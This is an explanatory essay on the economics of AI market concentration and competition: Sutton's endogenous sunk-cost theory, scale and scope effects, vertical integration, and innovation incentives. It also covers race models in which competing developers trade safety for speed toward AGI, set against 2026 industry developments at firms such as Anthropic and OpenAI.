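Now suppose developers can spend more to build a better model. Customers will pay 50% more for it, but it costs $6.2 billion to develop instead of $1 billion. If one of the eight firms develops it, that firm wins 39% of customers' spending and earns $9.8 billion. The other seven earn about $0.5 billion each, less than their models cost, so they have to spend more or leave. The market settles at four firms that each spend $4 billion. It is four times as large as the original market but has no more firms, because firms spend the extra revenue on development. In the original $16 billion market, the better model would have earned only $3.3 billion, so nobody would have developed it.

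In this simple version of Sutton's theory, the number of firms depends on how expensive quality is. If a 1% better model costs β% more to develop, then:

(N − 1)² / N = β / 2

The example uses a β of 4.5, which gives four firms. If quality were much cheaper to buy, with a β of 1, only two would survive. The formula doesn't include market size.

This result is weaker if the market is split into separate niches. The same $64 billion could come from four uses worth $16 billion each, such as programming and legal work, with each use needing its own model. Outspending rivals in one niche would then win no customers in the others. Each niche would hold four firms, so the whole market could hold sixteen. But if one model can serve all four uses, a developer can recover its costs from the full $64 billion, and the limit of four applies to the whole market. AI seems closer to the single-model case,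 since Epoch AI found that developers improve their models at nearly everything at once.

Sutton compared 20 food and drink markets in six countries, where firms tried to outspend each other mainly on advertising. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) found support for most of his predictions. The lowest concentration a market could have was higher where firms competed through advertising or research, and it fell more slowly as markets grew. These results only concern the minimum, so a single firm could still dominate a market.

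### Why low capture can lead to many firms or to few

A developer that keeps little of the value it creates has less money to outspend its rivals, which helps them survive. But the rivals have to pay for their own models, and low profits may drive them out of the market.

Suppose a price war in the $16 billion market cuts margins before development costs from 25% to 10%. A firm now needs $10 billion of revenue to pay for a $1 billion model, so only one can survive. Once the others have left, the survivor can raise prices.

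Suppose instead that margins fall to 10% because rivals can copy most of the leader's progress for $100 million. A copier needs only $1 billion in revenue to recover that cost, so many can survive. The leader still needs $10 billion, and it may be unable to pay for the research that the others copy. When firms keep little of the value they create, the market therefore supports few of them if each must pay the full cost of development, but many if the cause of low profits also makes it cheaper to catch up.

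Senyuta and Zigic, in *Managing Spillovers*, added copying of this kind to Sutton's theory and found that minimum concentration falls as spillovers grow, eventually to zero. In the earlier example, the outspending firm earned $9.8 billion because its model was 50% better than the others. If the other seven firms learned enough from it to cut this lead to 20%, it would earn only $4.2 billion on a model that cost $6.2 billion. It would have no reason to develop the model, and all eight firms could stay.

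Firms may also stay in a market because they can't recover their investment by leaving. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* examined 31 chemical products and found more producers where sunk costs were high relative to running costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. If nobody will buy a plant, its owner does better to keep producing as long as the product's price covers running costs. AI developers with long computing contracts face a similar choice, but their models may lose customers within months, whereas a chemical plant can run for decades.

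Both outcomes seem to be happening in AI. Distillation and open-weight models let many developers supply cheap models, but few can afford to compete at the frontier.

### Scale, scope and the assets around a model

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of a model into a large fixed cost for general training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each use, and a low cost for each answer. The average cost falls as a developer serves more customers (economies of scale) or more uses (economies of scope). If general training costs $3 billion and each adaptation costs $250 million, one developer can serve four uses for $4 billion. Four developers that each train a model for one use would spend $13 billion in total.

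An earlier version of the paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), described a strong tendency towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several can. GPT-4 was then well ahead of its rivals. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a popular ranking, and Korinek and Vipra called the competition fierce.

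Korinek and Vipra still thought the market might tip, as internet platform markets had. In that case, many firms would lose money for years, most would leave, and the one or few survivors would then collect monopoly profits. Economies of scale and scope could favour the leader, as could users' habits and the data from their use of a model. Korinek and Vipra expected network effects to matter less, because one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT.

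Economists disagree about how much a leading firm benefits from its users' data. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, the market moves towards monopoly if such data improves a model strongly enough relative to how fast the data loses its value. But Korinek and Vipra cite work by Joshua Gans showing that if extra data soon stops helping much, a firm that is behind may gain more from it than the leader does.

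They were also unsure whether development costs or the market would grow faster. If costs grow by a factor of 2.4 in a year and revenue grows by 50%, the formula for a fixed cost per firm implies that the market has room for about a fifth fewer firms. If revenue triples instead, the market has room for 12% more. Anthropic's revenue, at least, has recently grown much faster than the industry's training costs.

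No single company had come to dominate the market by autumn 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were competing closely for business customers, and Google had a large consumer audience. Korinek and Vipra described prices that barely covered running costs, which no longer fits Anthropic, given its high margins. Their point that high fixed costs lead to concentration has held up better. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also attributed concentration to high training costs, which only a few companies can afford.

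Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), reached a similar forecast by a different route. They used Teece's distinction between protecting knowledge and owning complementary assets. They doubted that patents and secrecy would keep innovative firms out for long, but expected established companies to limit entry through six assets:

- computing power for training
- systems for serving large numbers of users
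- expertise in safety and governance
- tests of model performance
- training data
- data from users that improves the model

New firms would mostly build applications on other companies' models, much as they build apps for smartphones.

Meta's Llama model is an example of the weakness of secrecy. Meta had offered the model's weights only to people who applied for access, but a copy appeared online in March 2023, about a week after applications opened. Within a month, outsiders had produced several adapted versions. By the end of that year, nearly 30% of new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants.

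Computing power is harder to obtain. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, estimates that a company buying new Nvidia chips in 2026 pays about 17.4 cents for each petabyte of data the chips read from memory, while an established company using older chips it has already paid for spends 5.4 cents. The comparison somewhat overstates the disadvantage, because only the first figure includes the price of the chips, and an established company also has to buy new chips when it expands. Until then, though, it can cut its prices to as low as its running costs.

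The 2026 market supports only part of the forecast by Azoulay and colleagues. New companies have developed models as well as applications. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, had one of the three highest-ranked models within 17 months of its founding. However, these companies needed enormous sums from investors and still depend on the owners of complementary assets. Anthropic, for example, depends on cloud companies that rent it servers and sell Claude for a fee. So far, control of these assets seems to have affected who receives the money more than how many companies develop models.

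### How customers become tied to a model family

Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for competition might be one "rogue" technology giant, probably Meta, that gave its models away. Meta released Llama's weights widely through 2025, but offered its 2026 model Muse Spark only through its own applications and a paid API. By then many developers were adapting open models from China. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

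Xu and colleagues examine why a developer might publish more or less about its models. In their theory, a software company pays an AI developer for a model and adapts it for its own customers. A second developer later offers an equally capable model at a low fee. The first developer's published tools make both models easier to adapt, while the software company's experience helps it only with the first developer's models. If both developers then charge the same fee, it stays with the first one when:

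k × Q ≥ η

Q is how much the company has adapted and used the first model, k is how useful that experience is, and η is how much the first developer has published. The company may therefore stay with that developer even if no contract requires it to.

The table applies the paper's formulas to values from one of its illustrations. The first developer can initially charge a fee of 2.5 or 0.5, and full openness is 1.5.

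| Strategy | Usefulness of experience (k) | Initial fee | Initial openness | Customer's later choice | Developer's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | Switches | 7.8 |
| Defend | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | Stays | 7.9 |
| Dominate | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | Stays | 9.0 |

When experience matters little, the developer charges a high fee, publishes everything and accepts that the customer will leave. When experience matters more, it publishes less to make switching harder. When experience matters a great deal, it does better to charge a low fee, so that the customer uses the model heavily and learns enough to stay even though more of the technology is public.

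A law requiring full openness can therefore backfire. In the last row, the developer could no longer keep the customer, so it would raise its initial fee to 2.5, and the customer's early use and adaptation of the model would fall from 5.1 to 3.1. The customer would later find the rival's model easier to adapt, so the law does harm overall only if the early loss exceeds this benefit. If the customer's experience also helps with other models, the harm can disappear.

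The theory leaves out the main reason to switch, a difference in capability, because it treats the two models as equally capable. It also describes a single customer, so it can't be used to predict how concentrated a market will become. Retool has moved back and forth between Anthropic and OpenAI, so it seems to have learned little that tied it to one of them.

### Chips, cloud computing, models and applications

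Concentration differs greatly between parts of the AI industry. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) counts the companies in each part. The shares in the table come from Korinek and Vipra and from the OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026). The last column gives the lowest Herfindahl-Hirschman index consistent with these shares.

| Part of the industry | Companies, 2025 | Largest shares, 2023 | Index, at least |
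|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | About 5 | No figure | No figure |
| Chip design | About 20 | Nvidia: 90% of graphics processors | 8,100 |
| Cloud computing | About 30 | Three largest companies: 74% | 1,800 |
| AI models | About 85 | OpenAI's models: 69% of spending; Google's: 7% | 4,800 |
| Applications | About 1,600 | No figure | No figure |

These figures are rough. The cloud share includes a lot of ordinary computing, and the figure for graphics processors leaves out Google's own AI chips, which Anthropic has since agreed to buy on a large scale. The model shares are badly out of date. Menlo Ventures' more recent estimates for companies' direct use of models imply an index of at least 2,000, though they cover a narrower market than the 2023 figure. The number of applications is also a poor measure of concentration in any one use, such as consumer chat, where ChatGPT is far ahead.

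The OECD finds much more competition among model developers than among their suppliers. It counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight, and a model usually kept that position for only a few months. This is consistent with Sutton, because many small firms can exist alongside a few that make most of the sales.

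The OECD nevertheless expects the risks to competition to grow. Companies that own data centres can cope better with rising energy costs, and may give favoured customers early access to the most capable models. Customers worried about security may prefer to buy a model and its protection from one large supplier. The OECD wants governments to watch partnerships and acquisitions closely and make switching easier, but warns that acting too early could hold back innovation.

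Competition authorities have raised similar concerns for several years. In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warned that companies could restrict access to computing or data, use their strength in existing markets to distort competition between models, and extend their power through partnerships. That July, it issued a joint statement on these risks with the American and European authorities. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers.

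Asoni and colleagues were more optimistic about competition among AI model developers. They argued that search engines and social networks had become concentrated because of network effects, learning from user data and free services that competitors couldn't undercut. They considered network effects and learning from user data weak for AI models, and developers charged for use, so a new developer could compete on price. The point about price fits business customers better than consumers, most of whom use free versions. Asoni and colleagues also expected network effects and learning from data to strengthen if AI became part of platforms that connect users.

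Four economists surveyed 323 people in business and other organisations. Among those whose organisations used AI, 80% reported tools based on at least two models. Only 47% of respondents who answered about cloud services used more than one provider. The survey went to a Harvard mailing list on digital business, and only 0.5% of recipients took part, so it probably overstates how many organisations use several models. Three of the economists had advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition in AI, and the fourth joined an advisory council at Anthropic after the data was collected.

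Asoni and colleagues also examined *vertical integration*, in which one company owns several stages of production. From 2015 to 2025, Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia bought 88 companies in the AI industry, mostly makers of applications. All other firms that made chips, models or computing services together bought 102.

Vertical integration can lower prices by removing a profit margin. Suppose an AI service needs $20 of computing a month per customer, and that it would have no customers at $100 a month and gain 1,000 for each dollar below that. If a cloud company and a developer each add their own margin, the cloud company charges the developer $60 per customer, and the developer charges each customer $80. The service has 20,000 customers, and the two companies together make a profit of $1.2 million a month. A merged company would charge $60, serve 40,000 customers and make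 $1.6 million.

But a cloud company that owns a developer also profits when rival developers struggle, so it may charge them more for computing or serve them last. Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft could do this to OpenAI, which then depended on it for cloud services. Anthropic has reduced this risk by buying from several suppliers. Partnerships can also strengthen competition, as when Nvidia backed CoreWeave, a new cloud company that competes with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

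Xu and colleagues add that a merger between a developer and the company that adapts its model can benefit customers if experience with that model is very useful. If it isn't, customers may lose more because the merged company won't switch to a rival model that is cheaper to adapt.

### Whether one project could pull far ahead

In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about a much more extreme kind of concentration, in which one AI project becomes more capable than all the others combined.

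Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design could use each improvement to find the next. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each split atom causes fewer than one other to split on average, and grows explosively if it causes more than one. The first project to cross the equivalent threshold might make more progress in a few weeks than its rivals had in years. Yudkowsky thought the rivals would struggle to benefit from that progress, because AI systems with different designs could not easily use each other's parts.

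In such a process, even a short head start could become decisive. If capability doubles every ten months, a project one month ahead of its rival is only 7% more capable. If capability starts doubling every week, the same lead makes it about twenty times as capable.

Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many modest improvements spread across many projects. A project that shares or trades its improvements gets access to everyone else's. He expected common standards to make this exchange easier, and thought these projects would outpace an isolated one that had to discover everything itself. He also argued that gains spread more widely in the industrial revolution than in earlier transitions because others could learn from the leaders.

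Korinek and Vipra describe a milder version of Yudkowsky's mechanism. A developer with better models can use them to write code and do research, so it may build the next model faster. Its lead grows only if further progress doesn't get harder too quickly.

The record up to mid-2026 fits Hanson's view better, since the lead changed often and major methods spread quickly. But Yudkowsky's claim was about AI that could improve itself without human researchers, which can't be tested against this record. Developers also publish less research than they did before ChatGPT. If they keep their best models to themselves too, rivals will get less from the exchange that Hanson expected.

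### Central control by the users of AI

AI could also make the industries that use it more concentrated. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because only people on the spot have much of the necessary knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think advanced AI could weaken this argument. It can record knowledge that used to be hard to write down and can process far more information than a person at headquarters.

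They compare a company whose headquarters owns its local branches with one whose branch managers own them. Local owners have a stronger reason to put effort into their branch, while headquarters can coordinate all the branches it is able to keep track of. Central ownership is certain to be better if:

λ > (N / K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

Suppose a chain has N branches and headquarters can keep track of K of them. Coordination multiplies the value of extra effort by λ, and a manager could achieve a fraction α of that value without headquarters. If the chain has 100 cafés, headquarters can keep track of 50 and α is 0.2, coordination would have to make extra effort 2.4 times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, 1.2 times is enough.

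Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give early examples from retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to decide when each shop should bake and when it should hand out samples. Walmart used a private satellite network to track sales in every shop and decided centrally what each would stock. Independent shops' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. These changes show that information technology can favour large firms, but they happened long before current AI, and cheap imports and transport probably contributed to the independent shops' decline.

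Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why decisions might stay local. People still handle rare situations better than AI in some fields, distant computers may react too slowly, and laws may require a doctor or pilot to remain in charge. They expect the technical limits to matter less as AI improves.

Even if they are right, central control within companies doesn't require a single AI developer. A few retail chains could each use a different model. Because large chains would be important customers, they could demand lower prices from competing developers than thousands of independent shops could. AI could then make retailing more concentrated while its developers keep a smaller share of the value they create.

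## What each pattern implies for the pace of progress

In the example of Sutton's theory, total spending on models doubled even though the number of developers fell from eight to four, but AI would not necessarily have improved twice as fast.

Competition affects the pace of progress in four ways. It changes how much more a developer earns by having the leading model, and how much money developers have for research. Developers also learn from each other, so they can skip experiments that a rival has already done. When they don't, they duplicate work.

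Duplicated work isn't always wasted. Suppose each developer has an independent 30% chance of finding a better training method. The chance that at least one finds it is 51% with two developers and 83% with five, although the fifth adds only 7 percentage points. If all five test the same idea, and it either works or doesn't, the other four add almost nothing.

### Whether monopolies innovate

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Joseph Schumpeter argued that large companies with some control over prices drive much of technical progress. A firm in a perfectly competitive market sells at cost, so it has no profit to spend on research, and competitors can copy its improvements before they pay off. Schumpeter worried less than other economists about high prices because he expected better products to eventually destroy a dominant firm's position, a process he called "creative destruction".

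The Bell System's history supports both his argument and the main objection to it. Its telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor in 1947. But an engineer there built an answering machine in the 1930s, and the company kept it off the market. Mark Clark's *Suppressing Innovation* (1993) attributes this to managers' fear that people would use the telephone less if someone could record their calls.

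Arrow's explanation is that a monopolist's invention partly replaces profit the firm already earns. Economists call this the replacement effect. In the earlier example, the process that cut costs to $7 was worth $12 million a year to an outsider but only $8.25 million to a monopolist.

Arrow's monopolist didn't have to worry that someone else would get the process first. Gilbert and Newbery examined that threat in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). In the same example, the monopolist would earn $12.25 million with the $7 process, but an outsider who had it could undercut the monopolist and leave it with no profit. Getting the process first is therefore worth the full $12.25 million to the monopolist, slightly more than to the outsider.

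Google's slow start with chatbots may be a case of the replacement effect. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and it announced a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021. But it did not release a rival to ChatGPT until March 2023. A chatbot that answers questions directly could cost Google some of the revenue from ads beside its search results. A chatbot that made things up could also hurt Google's reputation, so advertising may not have been the main reason for the delay. Once ChatGPT threatened to take those searches anyway, Google had the same reason to hurry as Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist.

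### The inverted U

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues, 2005) suggests that Schumpeter and his critics are right at different levels of competition. The study used data on 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. It measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited often, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Patenting rose with competition up to a middling level, then fell.

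Whether competition encourages or discourages research depends on how close the firms are. Suppose two equally advanced firms each earn $4 million when competition is weak and $1 million when it is strong. A firm that moves ahead earns $10 million, and the one left behind earns nothing. Moving ahead therefore adds $6 million under weak competition and $9 million under strong competition, so competition encourages research. But for a firm that is behind, catching up adds $4 million under weak competition and only $1 million under strong.

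When competition is weak, rival firms stay level for long periods, and more competition makes them try harder to innovate. When competition is strong, one firm soon gets ahead, so many industries have a leader and a discouraged follower, and more competition reduces innovation.

An invention can raise a firm's profit margin, so innovation may affect measured competition as well as be affected by it. Aghion and his co-authors therefore used policy changes that affected competition, such as the privatisations of the 1980s and the European single market, and still found the inverted U.

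Later studies suggest that the pattern isn't universal. Correa's *Innovation and Competition: An Unstable Relationship* (2012) reanalysed the same data and found that competition was associated with more innovation until the early 1980s, when a new American court strengthened patents, but had no clear relationship with it afterwards. Hashmi's *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (2013) found a slightly negative relationship among American manufacturers. Hashmi showed that the British and American results could be consistent if British firms were closer to each other in technology than American firms were.

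The evidence for the mechanism itself is stronger. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2018), Aghion, Bechtold, Cassar and Herz ran laboratory games in which participants paid for a chance to move ahead. Stronger competition made participants who were tied invest more and those who were behind invest less.

The leading AI developers seem to be nearly level with each other, since the median model to top Epoch AI's index has stayed there for only about seven weeks. Competition should therefore push them to do more research. But it should discourage research by a developer that is two years behind, unless that developer can catch up cheaply by copying.

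A close competitor can also slow progress. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), Goettler and Gordon estimated that the quality of PC processors would have improved 4.2% faster without AMD, though higher prices would have cost consumers $12 billion a year. Processors last for years, so even without AMD, Intel would have had to improve its chips to persuade customers to replace their old ones. An AI monopolist would face less of this pressure, because it rents out access to its models and can withdraw an old one.

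### A contest for the next model

A simple contest model separates the effect of the reward for winning from the effect of the number of rivals. Suppose n developers compete to build the next leading AI model, which will create value V. The winner captures a fraction s of V and the others get nothing. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total research spending.

If a developer spends x and all of them together spend X, its expected profit is

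(x / X) × sV − x

Each developer spends until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. For equal rivals, total spending is then

X = (n − 1)/n × sV

With V at 100 and s at 10%, two rivals spend 5 in total and five rivals spend 8. The last column of the table shows what happens if new rivals also force prices down, so that the capture rate is 20% divided by the number of developers.

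| Developers | Spending by each, capture rate 10% | Total spending, capture rate 10% | Total spending, falling capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 1.8 |

A single developer spends nothing because it wins whatever it does, an extreme version of Arrow's complacent monopolist. With the falling capture rate, spending peaks at two developers and then declines, much like the inverted U. The capture rate can also matter more than the number of rivals. Two developers spend 10 at a capture rate of 20%, which is more than any number of developers would spend at 10%.

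More spending doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Suppose a developer needs four times the money to go twice as fast, and that each developer spends 2.5 units when there are two of them but 1.6 when there are five. If they share nothing and luck plays no part, each of the five advances 20% more slowly than each of the two would, even though the industry spends 60% more. If they shared everything and never repeated an experiment, the extra spending would make progress 26% faster. But then no developer could gain a lead, so each would have less reason to spend the money.

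The contest also omits outside capital. It assumes that developers can always fund the research they want, which is true only while investors expect a large enough reward.

### How specialisation changes the contest

Suppose four developers compete for a market worth 100 at a capture rate of 10%, and spend 7.5 in total. If the market splits into two niches worth 50 each, with two developers in each, total spending falls to 5. But developers in niches can often charge more, and a capture rate of 15% would bring total spending back to 7.5. With only one developer in each niche, the formula gives zero spending.

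That last result is too extreme, because a better model lets even a specialised developer raise its price. In the earlier example based on Hotelling's street, two developers each earned $10 million a month when customers' tastes differed by $20. An improvement worth $15 to every user raised the leader's profit by $5.6 million. If tastes differ by only $2, each developer starts with a profit of $1 million a month. With the same improvement, the leader wins every customer at a price of $23 and earns $13 million, $12 million more than before.

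Displacement therefore doubles the reward for this improvement but leaves developers with a tenth of the money to pay for it. If the improvement costs $100 million, the specialised developer can save that much in 10 months and earn it back in 18. The developer in the displacement market would need more than eight years to save it but could earn it back in about eight months. That developer will move faster than the specialised one if investors fund the improvement in advance, but much more slowly if they don't.

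The difference in reward between specialisation and displacement is smaller if the rival is about to make the same improvement, because each developer then compares being ahead with being behind. Being ahead is worth $10 million a month more than being behind under specialisation, and $13 million more under displacement.

Specialised developers, like the makers of hospital and airport scanners, can also learn from each other without losing as much business. A coding company that publishes a better training method doesn't lose many customers if a legal AI company uses it. The two companies may still duplicate a lot of work, since each needs a strong general model before adapting it to its customers.

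### Races in which everyone can lose

In these examples, faster progress costs only money. Models of races to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of intellectual tasks), also include the risk of a catastrophe that harms every developer.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. The firms believe being first is enormously valuable.

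In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous. A firm with no rivals loses only time when it moves money to safety, but a firm with nine rivals also risks losing the race to one of them, so it puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Total research spending stays the same, whereas in the simple contest more rivals spend more, and in Sutton's theory they may spend less.

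Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. With more firms than that, AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that achieves it, but firms still race.

Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and a catastrophe costs every firm 60. With two firms and a 40% risk of catastrophe, achieving AGI has an expected value of 60 − 24 = 36. With five firms and a 70% risk, it is 30 − 42 = −12. A firm that stays out still expects to lose 42 if the others race just as recklessly. Joining gives it a one in five chance of winning, which is worth 6 and reduces its expected loss to 36. Each firm therefore does better by joining, even though all five would be better off if nobody raced.

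*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of when to invest. In the paper's "suicide region", firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose. It finds that making firms liable for harm, or having the winner share the prize, reduces the incentive to be first. Checking on competitors' research slows the early race but can make the final stage less stable.

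The critical number of firms also determines whether extra resources make AGI safer. In Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' model, giving each firm more money or computing power always speeds up AGI. When there are few firms, it can also improve safety, because they can put more into both speed and safety, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work. When there are many firms, extra resources make AGI riskier. A general limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety when there are few developers. The economists see more promise in having fewer firms and supporting them, or in a public project that puts safety first.

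An earlier model, *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), treats safety as something that slows a team down. Teams differ in ability. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

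When teams know each other's abilities, the leader can afford a safety level of

safety = lead in ability / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better to cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster is 80% at an enmity of 1 and 60% at an enmity of 0.5. If abilities vary evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so at an enmity of 1 the risk rises from 67% to 83%.

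*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that if ability varies more widely, teams probably give up a smaller part of their score for the same safety. It adds to the model a promise by developers to donate much of any extremely large profit, which makes winning less valuable to them.

Armstrong's model and the newer one by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors both imply that more competitors can make AI more dangerous, but only the newer one also explains when AGI arrives. Armstrong's model treats a team's money as part of its ability and has no arrival date, so it explains only which team wins and how careful that team is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman add that knowing more about each other's abilities makes teams less careful. If they are right, public test scores that show a close race may increase the danger, even if the scores also help customers choose.

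### Why the models disagree about the number of rivals

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the later paper he co-wrote. In this model, each firm decides how few restrictions to put on its technology. Fewer restrictions make it more competitive, but a catastrophe follows if any firm passes an unknown limit. The least careful firm therefore sets the risk for everyone, and a firm gains nothing by being more careful than that. With N rivals, the pressure on each to loosen its restrictions is

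α(N − 1)π / [N(N + π)]

Here π is the value of winning relative to the cost of a catastrophe, and α is how strongly better technology determines who wins. If α is 1 and winning is worth half the cost of a catastrophe, the pressure falls from 0.10 with two rivals to 0.07 with five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the outcome when there are many competitors. But if winning is worth three times the cost of a catastrophe, the pressure rises from 0.30 with two rivals to 0.33 with three. Polborn's finding that two rivals are the most dangerous number applies only if firms value winning less than they fear catastrophe.

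*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much competition could affect the pace of AI progress. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for improving its models, with 5% always going to safety research. A catastrophe at one developer ruins them all, and arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize.

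| Case | Computing power used to improve models | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three rivals | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five rivals | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three rivals, arriving early matters half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The table's figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the importance of arriving early so that three developers would use half of their computing power to improve their models. The table therefore shows how the pace would change if competition caused developers to do this, but it can't show that competition does.

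The fourth row is the closest to specialisation. If a late developer can still win its own customers, arriving first matters less, and all the developers slow down a lot. But Gan leaves out the income from customers. A specialised developer could use its steadier profits to buy more chips, which might offset some of the slowdown.

Gan also finds that if every developer published its discoveries immediately, they would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. This result depends on the model excluding the benefit of learning from rivals. In the model, three developers that publish everything advance no faster than one developer working alone with the same resources. If they divided up the work, they would have three times as much research to build on. Under Gan's assumption that four times the computing power doubles the speed of research, they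 could go about 1.7 times as fast for the same effort.

The models also differ on what happens when one developer slows down alone. The Harris School of Public Policy says a believable promise to be careful should make competitors slow down too. In Gan's main example, competitors don't respond to a little restraint and respond only partly to a lot. Whether they respond depends on how large the commercial prize is compared with what a developer keeps even if it loses.

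### Falling prices and rising spending in 2026

In 2026 developers cut their prices while spending more. Yeni Şafak, citing the investment research company Morningstar, reports that the price of processing text with AI has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024. After a drop that large, customers would need to process more than 30 times as much text to keep developers' revenue the same. Anthropic's revenue nevertheless multiplied by 3.6 between the first and third quarters of 2026, and its spending on computing and infrastructure multiplied by 2.9.

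This is consistent with the contest, where spending depends on the capture rate multiplied by the value created. If the capture rate halves from 10% to 5% while the value rises from 100 to 400, two rivals double their spending from 5 to 10. Demand for AI grew so quickly that developers could keep less of each dollar of value and still have more reason to invest. The same Morningstar analyst thinks even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI as long as use keeps growing at its current pace.

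2026 is a weak test of the theories, though, because the number of leading developers hardly changed, while demand, investors' money and the cost of an answer all changed. A better test would be a period in which demand stopped growing and price cuts continued. Under the contest theory, research spending would then fall.

The companies' statements provide some evidence about the pressure to keep up. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models may improve more slowly than those of competitors that take fewer safety precautions. In an earlier draft, Anthropic said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

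In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. He wanted American regulation of frontier models and, until then, voluntary cooperation between developers under a legal waiver from the government (Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*). Developers might need the waiver because antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit output, and an agreement to release models more slowly could look like a cartel even if its purpose was safety.

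Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's models as its own employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will give this access even if other developers don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The race models predict this, because letting evaluators in does little to hurt a developer's position in the race, while slowing down alone could make it lose the lead.

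A developer that didn't want to slow down would also have reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. Asking requires little change from the developer when no such rules are likely soon, and strict rules may be harder for smaller competitors to follow. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to give up safety.

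Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It commits companies to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop models, so Gan expects it to have no effect on the pace. In Gan's model, safer methods can speed up the race. When all three developers use 25% of their computing power for safety, they raise the share they use to improve models from 50% to 75%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%.

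Anthropic's own figure for safety research is much lower than 25%. The Indian Express reports that, in a sample week in July, 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety. The prospectus says that safety research competes with model development for chips, money and staff, as it does in Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' model. But some safety work also makes an AI model more useful. A company will pay more for an AI agent that doesn't delete its files, so developers may have to choose between safety and sales less often than they do in these economic models.

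Long contracts add to the pressure to keep up the pace of research. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* notes that Anthropic can't cancel most of its agreements for computing power. If it slowed its research, it could use the chips to serve more customers, but only if its older models still attracted enough of them.

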